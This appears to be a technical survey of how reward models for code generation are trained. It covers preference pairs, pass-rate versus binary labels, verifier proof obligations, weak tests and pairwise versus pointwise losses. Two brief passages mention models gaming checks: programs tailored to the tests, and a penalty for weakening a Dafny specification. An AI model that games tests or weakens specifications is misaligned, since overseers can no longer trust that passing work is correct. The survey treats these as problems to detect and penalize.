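Pairs can also come from code that people wrote. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages, covering five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Many come from GitHub commits that changed a single file. Classifiers picked out commits aimed at one of the criteria, several language models had to agree on each commit's purpose, and a language model wrote an instruction that the file could plausibly answer. The file after the commit counts as better than the file before it. This doesn't require running any code, so it also works for code with dependencies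 that a sandbox can't easily supply. The remaining pairs come from programming contests and from model-written answers with deliberately inserted bugs.

Paul and colleagues tested their reward models alongside AceCoder's and CodeScaler's. The table's first results column shows accuracy on pairs that differ in correctness, across all eight languages. The other columns use Python programs for contest problems. Hits@10 measures how well a model places the fully correct programs among its ten highest-scored of 40, and rank correlation compares its order of all 40 with their test results. The adversarial pairs come from Aletheia, whose developers altered incorrect programs to look better and correct ones to look worse.

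| Reward model | Correctness pairs | Hits@10 | Rank correlation | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 91.4 | 0.39 | 57.7 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 96.4 | 0.44 | 75.4 |
| AceCode-RM-7B | 82.5 | 35.5 | −0.01 | 63.0 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 96.3 | 0.44 | 74.5 |

CodeScaler is the Skywork model trained further on Zhu and colleagues' pairs. That training barely changed its accuracy on the broad set of correctness pairs but raised it by almost 18 points on the adversarial ones. The model seems to have learned a lot about contest programs from the pairs but little about other code. Paul and colleagues found the same weakness in most existing reward models, which did much worse on code from commits than on contest solutions.

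AceCoder's model ranked 40 contest programs surprisingly badly, given its gains in best-of-N selection. This may be because it trained on short exercises rather than contest problems, or because it never trained on programs that fail every test, which are common among attempts at hard problems. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and in Zhu and colleagues' best-of-8 comparison the same model scored less than a point below Skywork's.

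Themis-RM ranked contest programs as well as CodeScaler did, although much of its training data was human-written code. Good ranking therefore does not require on-policy programs. They may still make training more efficient, since Themis-RM used about seven times as many pairs as CodeScaler and an extra stage of training on general preferences.

Training on pairs from several languages helped more reliably. A Themis model trained on 50,000 Python pairs averaged 78.6% over the eight languages. Spreading the same number of pairs across all eight raised the average to 85.3% and lowered the Python score by less than a point.

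### How wrong should the worse program be?

A hard negative is an incorrect program that is difficult to tell from a correct one. Venkatkrishna and colleagues define difficulty by the share of tests the incorrect programs pass, which is at most 50% in easy comparisons and 70% to 90% in hard ones. The programs in a hard comparison also look more alike. The average similarity of their embeddings (vectors that summarize a text) was 0.93, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.90 in the training set, which contains only easy comparisons.

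By this standard, AceCoder's negatives are almost all easy. The two programs' pass rates must differ by more than 40 points, so the worse one always passes less than 60% of the tests. Once the model separates the scores of an easy pair, it learns little more from that pair. CodeScaler's rule also admits negatives that fail only one test.

Hard negatives have the drawback of depending on the accuracy of individual tests. Suppose a question has 16 tests and one of them expects a wrong answer. A correct program passes 15 of the 16, or 94%, but a faulty program can pass all 16 by making the same mistake as the test. The strict rule then ranks the faulty program above the correct one. AceCoder's rule doesn't pair the two, because the gap is only 6 percentage points, and it can still use the correct program as a good example. If the failed test is right, though, AceCoder's rule may use a program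 with a real bug as a good example. Requiring a wide gap therefore suits AceCoder's machine-written tests. The strict rule suits verified tests, and Zhu and colleagues got better results with it on DeepCoder.

Even trained reward models struggle to tell correct solutions from near misses, programs that pass most tests but not all. Paul and colleagues' benchmark includes a set of these, and only their own larger models and a handful of others could reliably distinguish them from correct solutions. The set has just 37 pairs, so differences between individual models on it mean little.

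Developers who can't find enough near misses can make them by damaging correct programs. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for optimization problems, such as planning the cheapest diet that meets nutritional needs. A language model turns the problem description into code for a solver. When it fails, the code typically runs but solves the wrong problem. Zhou and colleagues sampled programs, threw out those that crashed or had no feasible solution, and labeled the rest by whether their optimal value matched the known one to within one part in a million.

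One method applied ten kinds of mutation to correct programs. Some change the variables, for example by allowing fractions where the problem needs whole numbers. Others change the objective (maximizing instead of minimizing) or the constraints (flipping an inequality or deleting a constraint). Any mutant that still ran and returned a value became a hard negative. This produced 8,254 pairs from 3,000 problems. After training on them, a 4-billion-parameter model distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.74–0.83 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.55–0.62 before training.

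Mutation can produce errors that a check of the final answer would miss. Deleting a constraint that happens not to affect the optimum leaves the answer unchanged, but the program no longer describes the problem. Checking only the answer labels sampled programs with such errors as correct. In one case, the problem called for investing exactly 200,000 yuan, but the program allowed any amount up to 200,000. The optimum was the same because investing the full amount was best. Mutation can also cause a correct program to be labeled wrong, for example by swapping x and y in the constraint x + y ≤ 10, which changes nothing.

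Zhou and colleagues also tested whether their reward model's scores depended on the problem description. For a diet problem that required whole units of food, a program that enforced this requirement scored 0.72. When they edited only the description to allow fractional amounts, the unchanged program's score fell to 0.41. This mismatch is much subtler than pairing a program with an unrelated problem, but it is a single example.

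### Shortcuts in the pairs

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can learn to use any feature that separates the better program from the worse one, even if it is unrelated to correctness. If better programs tend to be longer, the model can learn to score longer programs higher. Yu and colleagues checked for this and found that their chosen and rejected programs had similar average lengths. Similar averages rule out the simplest form of length bias, but not a bias on particular kinds of problem.

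A language model asked to insert a bug may add a comment pointing it out, and the reward model can then identify the broken program from the comment alone. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a training set, Code-Preference-Pairs, whose developers removed such comments so that style would not reveal which program was broken. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* warns of the same problem with synthetic errors in reasoning steps. Sampled programs are less prone to this problem because the same model wrote both programs in the same way, and only the test results distinguish them.

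*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs from explanations instead of programs. The pairs train a reward model to score the reasoning that a language model writes before its code. Test results are an imperfect label for this reasoning, since a sound plan can fail over a missing import and a flawed one can pass by luck. *ReCode* therefore has a language model write a base explanation, an improved version and a damaged one, and forms pairs from the three. Each rewriting prompt targets a specific feature, such as factual accuracy or a missing logical step, because a general request might change only the style.

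### How many pairs, and from which problems?

The number of pairs kept per problem is smaller than the sampled programs would allow. Sixteen programs can form up to 64 pairs that each match a correct program with an incorrect one, but AceCoder's rule kept an average of 6.6 per question, counting only questions with at least one pair. CodeScaler's 52,574 pairs amount to about two per problem, although a single group of eight programs can form up to 16. Keeping only a few pairs per problem loses little information, because pairs built from the same programs overlap heavily.

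Losing whole problems is more serious. Of AceCoder's 87,149 filtered questions, 40,531 (47%) produced no pairs. Some were probably too easy, with nearly every program passing, and others too hard, with no program passing more than 80% of the tests. The earlier filter had removed 36,857 questions that kept fewer than five tests, and these probably included many that the larger model couldn't solve. AceCoder's reward model therefore trained mostly on questions of medium difficulty for one 7-billion-parameter model. Pointwise training could have also used the questions that produced no pairs.

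Sampling during reinforcement learning eases this limitation somewhat. A language model that fails all eight attempts at a coding problem early in the run may solve it a hundred steps later, and the problem then starts to produce pairs.

Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRL*, tried to repair failed programs instead. They work on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, in which language models often write code that doesn't compile. They sample ten programs per question and use the same pair rule as AceCoder. But when a program passes less than 20% of its tests, the language model is given the error messages and revises the program, for up to two rounds. The original program then receives the average score of its revisions. A design that fails only because of a missing semicolon can therefore enter a pair, whereas AceCoder would have discarded it. However, its label no longer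 describes the program as written. If all the revisions pass every test, code that doesn't compile gets a score of 1 and can rank above a program that compiles and passes half of its tests.

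## Should a program that passes more tests rank above one that passes fewer?

Programming contests modelled on the International Olympiad in Informatics usually give points for each test a program passes, while those modelled on the ICPC, a university competition, accept only programs that pass every test. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers face the same choice when they turn test results into training labels. Strict labels treat all failing programs alike, while graded labels rank them by pass rate.

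Graded labels are most useful on hard problems. When all 16 programs for a problem fail, strict labels provide no pairs for training a reward model and no signal for GRPO, but pass rates yield up to 120 pairs.

Strict labels can therefore waste a lot of data. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to rank their own programs by correctness. They sampled 64 programs for each of about 10,000 contest problems, but with their main model, only about 6,900 problems produced a usable mix of correct and incorrect programs. Graded labels could have recovered some of the problems that the model always failed, but not those it always solved.

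Jiao and colleagues still chose strict labels because a program that fails on one edge case is incorrect however many other tests it passes, and because the pass rate depends partly on how many tests happen to cover a particular mistake.

### One bug, two pass rates

The perfect-square programs from the first section show how much the choice of tests can matter. Program B crashes on negative numbers, and program C goes wrong only when its input is itself a perfect square. Suppose two people each write 20 valid tests for the task:

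| | Suite 1 | Suite 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on negative numbers | 1 | 12 |
| Tests on perfect squares | 10 | 2 |
| Other tests | 9 | 6 |
| Pass rate of program B | 95% | 40% |
| Pass rate of program C | 50% | 90% |

Program B's single bug makes it fail one test in the first suite and twelve in the second, so B ranks above C under the first suite and below it under the second. AceCoder's threshold rule, which requires a gap of more than 40 points, would accept both pairs even though they contradict each other. The strict label is "fail" for both programs under both suites. It requires only one test that exposes each bug, whereas the pass rate depends on how many tests do.

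Giving harder tests more weight doesn't fully solve this, because a large number of easy tests can still outweigh them. *Beyond Binary* (2026), a paper on partial-credit rewards, gives an example with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. The first program scores higher unless a hard test counts for more than eight easy ones. The paper therefore divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty. If each group were worth one point in total, the first program would score 0.9 and the second 1.0.

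Jiao and colleagues did not test their argument against graded labels, since the three ranking rewards they compared all used strict ones.

### CodeScaler with a looser definition of "good"

Zhu and colleagues did run a comparison. They trained a second version of CodeScaler in which any program that passed more than 70% of its tests counted as a good example. They then used each version as the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base, and separately to pick the best of eight programs:

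| Benchmark | RL, strict pairs | RL, 70% threshold | Best-of-8, strict pairs | Best-of-8, 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.80 | 24.20 | 41.29 | 40.84 |
| CodeContests | 33.94 | 35.04 | 36.82 | 35.88 |
| MBPP | 75.90 | 71.09 | 80.09 | 79.64 |
| CodeForces | 19.61 | 21.44 | 13.33 | 13.28 |
| Average | 38.56 | 37.94 | 42.88 | 42.41 |

Strict pairs have the better average in both reinforcement learning and best-of-8 selection, but their lead in reinforcement learning depends on MBPP, a set of short exercises where the looser version scored almost five points lower than strict pairs. The looser version did better on CodeContests and CodeForces, which are both collections of contest problems, and without MBPP its average would be 26.9 against 26.1 for strict pairs. In best-of-8 selection, strict pairs won on all four benchmarks, but by less than a point each time.

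The split may arise because the language model already solves most MBPP tasks, so it mainly needs a reward that separates correct programs from near misses. It fails much more often on contest problems, where a reward that gives failing programs more credit for passing more tests may help more. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They attribute the lower averages to noise, because a program with a high pass rate may still contain logical errors.

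The experiment also doesn't show the effect of ranking every program by its pass rate. The looser version still sorts programs into good and bad and only moves the boundary, so a program that passes 75% of its tests counts as just as good as one that passes them all.

### Pass rates as rewards

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested using the full pass rate directly as the reward, with no learned reward model. They trained three language models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, with 16 programs per problem at each of 768 steps. Only the reward differed between paired runs. They also trained one model with RLOO, which compares each program with the average of the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

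The table shows results on 403 held-out problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program is correct, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs is correct.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
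| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Pass@1 was nearly the same under the pass-rate and binary rewards except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward was ahead by about two points. The binary reward gave higher pass@16 in every case. In the first setup, the pass-rate reward led to faster progress at first, but the advantage disappeared. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did starting with pass rates and switching to the binary reward after a third of training.

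The pass-rate reward provided more varied feedback. Among groups whose programs did not all score the same, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards. Li and colleagues checked whether this feedback moved the model towards correct programs. They took 392 problems on which all 16 programs had failed, found a correct solution to each with a stronger model, and measured how one update changed the probability of that solution. The change was close to zero because some failed programs raised the probability and others lowered it.

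To find out why, they had a language model compare each failed program with the correct solution. It labelled a program "helpful" if it was close to the solution and needed only small fixes, and "harmful" if it used a different algorithm, was too slow or was tailored to the tests. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems. On 116 of these (36.5%), a harmful program had a higher pass rate than every helpful one. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before its arithmetic on huge integers became too slow, while a more promising program scored lower because of a logical error.

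The classification depends on a language model's judgment, so Li and colleagues repeated it with other prompts and a second judge. The 36.5% figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. They had also found that on 57.4% of problems, the update rewarded a harmful program while penalizing a helpful one. That figure was much less stable and fell as low as 21.5%. Li and colleagues studied only Python contest-style problems and did not tune the training settings separately for each reward.

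A smaller amount of partial credit seems to work better. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, gave a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and one tenth of the pass rate for anything in between. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 contest problems. Compared with a binary reward, this reward raised the LiveCodeBench score from 65.4 to 66.3 with the original tests and from 67.8 to 68.4 with an improved set. When they did not filter invalid tests out of the improved set, the score rose from 66.0 to 67.2.

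The size of the partial credit matters because of how GRPO turns rewards into updates. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. For a group of four programs, one of them correct, the results are:

| Pass rate | Binary reward | Full pass rate | One tenth of pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1.73 | +1.05 | +1.73 |
| 90% | −0.58 | +0.77 | −0.49 |
| 50% | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.58 |
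| 10% | −0.58 | −1.47 | −0.66 |

With the full pass rate, training makes the program that passes 90% of the tests more likely, even though a correct program is available. With one tenth of the pass rate, only the correct program becomes more likely.

This advantage disappears when every program in a group fails. Dividing all rewards by ten also divides their standard deviation by ten, so unless a program passes no tests, the updates are the same as with the full pass rate. Small partial credit therefore doesn't fix the conflicting updates that Li and colleagues found. But groups with no correct program were probably less common in the newer study, which kept only problems that the model had solved in 20% to 90% of trials. At a success rate of 20%, a group of eight contains no correct program about 17% of the time. At the end of Li and colleagues' main comparison, 22% of the training problems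 were still unsolved under both rewards.

### Why proof obligations make a better scale

Graded rewards have a much larger advantage when a program verifier replaces the tests. A program verifier is software that tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. It breaks this task into separate statements to prove, called proof obligations. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used the share of obligations a program meets as a graded reward. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the verification language Dafny, and measured how many held-out tasks ended in a fully verified program:

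| Training | Writing code and proof | Writing only the proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Binary reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Graded reward | 93.5% | 76.7% |

The training setup was the same for both rewards, except that each code-writing run also used a separate model for completing proofs, trained with the same type of reward as the main model. The proof model can't explain most of the gap, because the graded reward reached 88.7% without one.

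Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, where only the graded reward provides a signal. That doesn't explain why the gap was so small for proofs alone, since the untrained model's success rate was about the same on both tasks.

Obligations avoid some of the weaknesses of test counts. One of the paper's examples is a function that searches an array for a value x. It must return the position of the first match, or the array's length if there is none. The specification makes three promises about the result:

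- It lies between 0 and the array's length.
- If it is less than the length, the element at that position is x.
- No earlier element is x.

A useless program that always returns the array's length passes only the tests where x is missing from the array, so its pass rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the test set. It always meets the first two conditions and fails the third, however many examples are tried. A pass rate counts forty tests of one edge case forty times, even though a single condition can cover all forty inputs and count once.

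The useless program still meets two out of three obligations, so scoring by obligations can also reward little progress. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting the obligations. For code writing, obligations about the result get a weight of 1, safety conditions such as staying within an array's bounds get 0.5, and conditions that mainly support the proof get 0.25. With equal weights, a program with nothing proved about its result could score about as well as one whose result was proved for a simple case.

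Two other features of the reward help. The number of obligations is fixed before the model starts, so a program can't improve its score by adding easy ones. Full verification earns a bonus of 2, while partial proofs score at most 1, so no partial proof can outrank a complete one. The reward also penalizes cheating, such as weakening the specification. The binary reward had none of these graded terms, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. Ma and colleagues also didn't try test pass rate as a reward on the same tasks, so their results may differ from Li and colleagues' partly because of the tasks and models.

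### When a wrong program passes every test

Unlike a verified program, which meets its specification on every input, a program that passes all its tests may still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe a synthetic problem about counting flower arrangements, where the input n can be as large as 30 but the tests stop at 9. A brute-force program with exponential running time passes every test, although it would exceed the time limit on larger inputs. Its strict label is "correct" and its pass rate is 100%, so using graded labels instead of strict ones doesn't help.

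Graded labels do help when a faulty test rejects a correct program, because one failure lowers the program's pass rate only slightly. This may be why Zhang, Yan and colleagues found that partial credit helped most with unfiltered tests. Even after filtering, they found that about 10% of their tests were invalid. If those were spread evenly, a suite of 40 tests would contain four invalid ones, enough for a rule that requires passing every test to reject many correct programs.

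False passes are common with weak tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang sampled programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that 15.3% of those that passed MBPP's original tests failed a larger set. These false passes were concentrated on certain tasks. During reinforcement learning on 250 tasks, they made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the 77 tasks where they had appeared beforehand, and 2.1% on the rest. The larger set also has faulty tests, so not all of the programs that failed it were wrong. An audit of all 2,821 cases confirmed that 47.6% were wrong.

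A false pass gives pointwise training one wrong label, but its effect on pairs depends on the other programs in the group. In the earlier example with four correct programs, one false pass made a fifth of the pairs wrong. If no program is correct, every pair ranks one incorrect program above another, while pointwise training still gets correct labels for the programs that fail. In Zhang's experiments with three small models, 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing programs had only false passes.

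Weak tests seem to harm reward models. Zhu and colleagues trained a language model on a third set of problems, once with the DeepCoder version of their reward model and once with the KodCode version, whose labels came from machine-written tests. The language model scored 11.58 on CodeForces with the KodCode version and 15.95 with the DeepCoder version. It also scored 2.56 points lower on CodeContests and 0.71 lower on LiveCodeBench with the KodCode version. The two collections differ in their problems as well as their tests, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

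Evidence is mixed on whether weak tests harm training when they supply the reward directly. Zhang trained models with either MBPP's original tests or the larger set. After 400 steps, the main model's success rate on held-out tasks was only 0.2 points lower with the original tests. The false passes were mostly mistakes the model already made before training, and they did not become more common. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained briefly on short tasks, so the small effect may not carry over to larger runs. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), by contrast, found that adding problems with weak tests could make training settle early on a poor result or even collapse. Adding problems with faulty tests that reject correct programs had similar effects.

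Developers can look for weak tests before they build labels. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them on both sets of tests. The share of false passes in this sample predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

They can also write better tests. Zhang, Yan and colleagues collected programs that passed some tests but not all, then asked a language model to write new tests that those programs would fail. They grouped the tests by which faulty programs each one caught and drew from every group, which limits how often the same bug counts. With a binary reward and about 40 tests per problem, the new tests raised the LiveCodeBench score from 65.4 to 67.8, a gain at least twice as large as partial credit gave with any of their test sets.

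## Why might ranking be easier to learn than correctness?

A program's chance of being correct depends heavily on how hard its problem is. A reward model that recognizes hard problems can therefore predict many labels without examining the programs. This lowers a pointwise loss but doesn't help the model choose among several programs for the same problem.

### The difficulty shortcut

Suppose half of the training problems are easy, with 90% of sampled programs correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A model that gives every program a 50% chance of being correct has a mean cross-entropy of 0.693. If it learns to tell easy problems from hard ones and predicts 90% or 10% accordingly, its cross-entropy falls by more than half, to 0.325, even though it still gives all programs for a problem the same score.

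Another model can't detect problem difficulty, but it has learned to detect a feature that appears in 80% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, on easy and hard problems alike. The table compares these two models with one that uses both kinds of information. Pooled AUC is the chance that a random correct program outscores a random incorrect one when programs from all problems are mixed. Within-problem accuracy is the same chance when both programs are for the same problem. Ties count as half in both.

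| | Difficulty only | Sign only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.252 |
| Programs classified correctly | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Pooled AUC | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Mean Bradley-Terry loss | 0.693 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| Within-problem accuracy | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Success in best-of-8 | 50% | 63% | 63% |

The difficulty-only model beats the sign-only model on the first three measures, but its choices are no better than random. Pairing programs from the same problem removes the shortcut because both programs share a difficulty, so knowing it doesn't lower the Bradley-Terry loss below 0.693.

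Pointwise training can still teach a model more than the difficulty shortcut. Once a model has learned the difficulty, learning the sign lowers its cross-entropy from 0.325 to 0.252. But this gain is only a fifth as large as the gain from difficulty, and accuracy doesn't change. A developer who uses accuracy to decide when to stop training could miss the improvement that matters for selection.

If almost all programs for a problem share a label, a model can predict that label from the problem alone. Real datasets seem to allow this shortcut. In Jiao and colleagues' sample of contest problems, nearly a third gave no usable mix of correct and incorrect programs. How well the shortcut works on new problems depends on how clearly the problem statement shows how hard the problem is.

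### Matched pairs in medical statistics

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study whether an exposure is linked to a disease. Age, for example, may affect the risk far more than the exposure does. In a matched case-control study, researchers therefore compare each patient with one or more healthy people who are similar in such respects. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* gives the usual model for the probability π that person i in matched set n has the disease:

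log(π / (1 − π)) = αₙ + uᵢₙ · β

Here uᵢₙ lists the person's risk factors, β contains their effects, and αₙ is a baseline for the whole set. The researchers want β and have no interest in the baselines. Conditional logistic regression removes the baselines by using the fact that exactly one person in each set has the disease. For one patient with exposure u₁ and one healthy person with exposure u₀, *Addressing data privacy in matched studies via virtual pooling* gives the resulting likelihood:

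e^(βu₁) / (e^(βu₁) + e^(βu₀))

This is the Bradley-Terry probability with βu as the score. For code reward models, the problem corresponds to the matched set, the correct program to the patient, and α to the problem's difficulty.

A pointwise loss would also lose the shortcut if each pair had its own adjustable offset a. For one correct and one incorrect program, the cross-entropy would be

−log σ(r⁺ + a) − log σ(−r⁻ − a)

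This is lowest when a = −(r⁺ + r⁻)/2, where it equals −2 log σ(Δ/2), twice the Bradley-Terry loss with a temperature of 2. So for a single pair, the two losses differ only in the offset and scale.

However, pairs of solutions to the same problem can't teach a reward model which problems are hard, just as a study that matches people by age can't estimate the effect of age.

### When difficulty misleads a pointwise model

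Difficulty can also distort what a pointwise model learns about the programs themselves. Suppose recursion, in which a function calls itself, appears in 20% of programs for easy problems and 80% of programs for hard ones. The shares of correct programs are:

| | With recursion | Without recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 98% | 88% |
| Hard problems | 12% | 2% |
| All problems | 29% | 71% |

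Recursive programs are 10 percentage points more likely to be correct on both easy and hard problems. But recursion is more common on hard problems, so recursive programs are correct less often overall. A pointwise model that could detect recursion but not difficulty would wrongly learn to rank recursive programs lower. Training on pairs of programs for the same problem would give the right order, and so would a pointwise loss if the model could also detect difficulty.

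Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyze this problem mathematically. They assume that the expected reward for response y to prompt x has two parts:

r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x)

The function f* belongs to the set of functions that the reward model can represent. The offset b* can be anything, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. They compare two ways of fitting a model to observed rewards:

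- Value regression minimizes the squared error between each score and its reward.
- Value difference regression minimizes the squared error between the gap in scores and the gap in rewards, for pairs of responses to the same prompt.

Difference regression gives the same result as subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the rewards before fitting. GRPO also subtracts each prompt's average reward from its rewards.

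The training data contain Nₓ prompts with several responses each, for N responses in total. Lee and colleagues measure the error after removing each prompt's average, so only the gaps between responses count. If the model can represent M functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the mean squared error is at most:

Value regression: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/Nₓ + σ²/N] · log(M/δ)

Difference regression: [F²/Nₓ + (σ² + F·R)/N] · log(M/δ)

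These formulas leave out constant factors inside the brackets. The terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Value regression | Difference regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε | ε is the lowest mean squared error that any available function reaches on the expected rewards | stays however much data there is | absent |
| F² | F is the largest score, positive or negative, that any available function gives | shrinks with more prompts | shrinks with more prompts |
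| F·R | R is the largest size a reward can have | shrinks with more prompts | shrinks with more responses in total |
| σ² | the noise in the rewards | shrinks with more responses in total | shrinks with more responses in total |
| log(M/δ) | the cost of choosing among M functions | the same | the same |

The main difference is the 2ε term. An offset that the model can't represent adds to ε, even though it doesn't affect which response is best. In the example of easy and hard problems, average correctness is 0.9 or 0.1, which has a variance of 0.16. If all of that variance went into ε, the value regression bound would be at least 0.32. Giving every program the same score produces an error of only 0.09, so the bound would guarantee nothing useful.

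The F·R term matters most when the offsets make rewards much larger than the gaps between responses. With pass-or-fail labels, R is 1, and F must be at least 0.5 for the model to represent a full gap between a correct and an incorrect program. Difference regression therefore gains little from this term on code. Both bounds also contain F²/Nₓ, so sampling more programs for the same problems can't replace a wider range of problems.

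These are upper limits on the error, so a worse bound doesn't prove that a method performs worse. Lee and colleagues therefore also construct a case in which value regression keeps choosing inferior responses, however many prompts it trains on. In the same case, difference regression chooses the best responses with a probability that approaches 1. Something similar would happen if a developer had to choose between the difficulty-only and sign-only models above. Cross-entropy would favor the difficulty-only model with any amount of data, while the Bradley-Terry loss would favor the sign-only model.

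The theory makes the demanding assumption that f* captures every gap between responses exactly. For pass-or-fail labels, the model would have to be able to represent a function that scores every correct program exactly 1 higher than every incorrect one. Real reward models often misjudge programs, and subtracting one score from another doesn't remove errors that depend on the program. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to check how well the assumption holds for language models.

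### Why differencing can raise variance

Lee and colleagues also study linear models, which multiply fixed features by learned weights, as a linear head on a frozen network does. For these models, neither method is always better. Differencing still removes the bias that offsets cause, but it discards comparisons between prompts, which can be informative.

Suppose all problems are equally hard, and for nearly every problem either all programs use recursion or none do. Pairs of programs from the same problem then contain almost no evidence about whether recursion predicts correctness. A pointwise loss can use evidence from across problems, and that evidence isn't misleading because difficulty doesn't vary.

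Part of each method's error bound grows with a factor that reflects how often the data contain useful variation. In one of the paper's examples, a single feature equals 2 for a fraction p of responses and 1 for the rest. The factor is 4/(1 + 3p) for value regression and 1/(2p(1 − p)) for difference regression. If p is 1%, the factor is 3.9 for value regression but 50.5 for difference regression, because only about 2% of pairs contain responses with different feature values. In another example, a feature describes the prompt and is active for only 1% of prompts. Difference regression then has the smaller factor, 2 compared with 50.5 for value regression.

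Lee and colleagues simulated the tradeoff between the two effects using 200 prompts with eight responses each. Each response was one of two kinds, and which kind was better depended on the prompt. They varied how often the less common kind appeared and how large the offsets were. The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, where regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best response. A positive number means difference regression had lower regret.

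| Share of the less common kind | No offset | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.0090 | +0.0340 | +0.1250 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

When each prompt had only one kind of response, difference regression couldn't learn which kind was better, and value regression did much better. With even 2% of the other kind, value regression lost nearly all of this advantage, and it fell further behind difference regression as the offset grew. When both kinds were equally common, the offset mattered little because it was no longer correlated with the kind of response. Similarly, in the recursion example, difficulty misleads the model only because recursion is more common on hard problems.

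A developer who doesn't know how large the offsets are can combine the two losses. Lee and colleagues chose the mix with the lowest difference loss on held-out prompts. That mix's regret was close to the better method's, except when one kind of response was missing.

### Experiments with language models

Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on 1,000 prompts from seven collections, including MBPP and two sets of math problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models supplied the rewards. The researchers trained linear scorers on 800 prompts, using between 2 and 512 responses per prompt. Each scorer then chose one of the 1,000 responses to each of the remaining 200 prompts.

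With 64 or more responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret under all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Code reward models usually train on far fewer programs per problem (AceCoder uses 16), and the advantage was not consistent below 64 responses. Rewards from another reward model may also contain larger offsets than test results do.

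The theory covers squared differences, which use the size of each gap. Lee and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the same tradeoff applies to the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the order.

One experiment compared a Bradley-Terry-type pairwise loss with value regression on competition math, where the reward model scored possible next steps in a solution. The labels came from how often each step had led to a correct answer. With a linear head, the pairwise loss led to 16 correct answers on 100 test problems and value regression led to 15. With a small neural network instead of the linear head, the results were 13 and 10. Each result comes from a single search run, so differences of one and three problems are weak evidence.

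### Can classification give the right order?

A reward model used only to select responses doesn't need accurate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that it needs only "order consistency", meaning that its scores rank responses in order of their true quality. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as doubling every score, leaves the choice unchanged. Their definition also covers the order of responses to different prompts, which best-of-N selection doesn't require.

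The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to learn this order, and Sun and colleagues propose ordinary classification as another. They label the preferred response in each pair 1 and the other 0, then train a classifier on these labels, as in one of the Skywork-Reward experiments. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to win a comparison, and its output before the sigmoid is the score. Developers can use almost any classifier, including decision trees.

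Sun and colleagues compared the losses on two sets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using responses from six language models. An existing reward model replaced human judges, and each trained model chose the best of 500 responses. Overall, classification did better than the Bradley-Terry loss. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance held up less well than classification's as that share rose.

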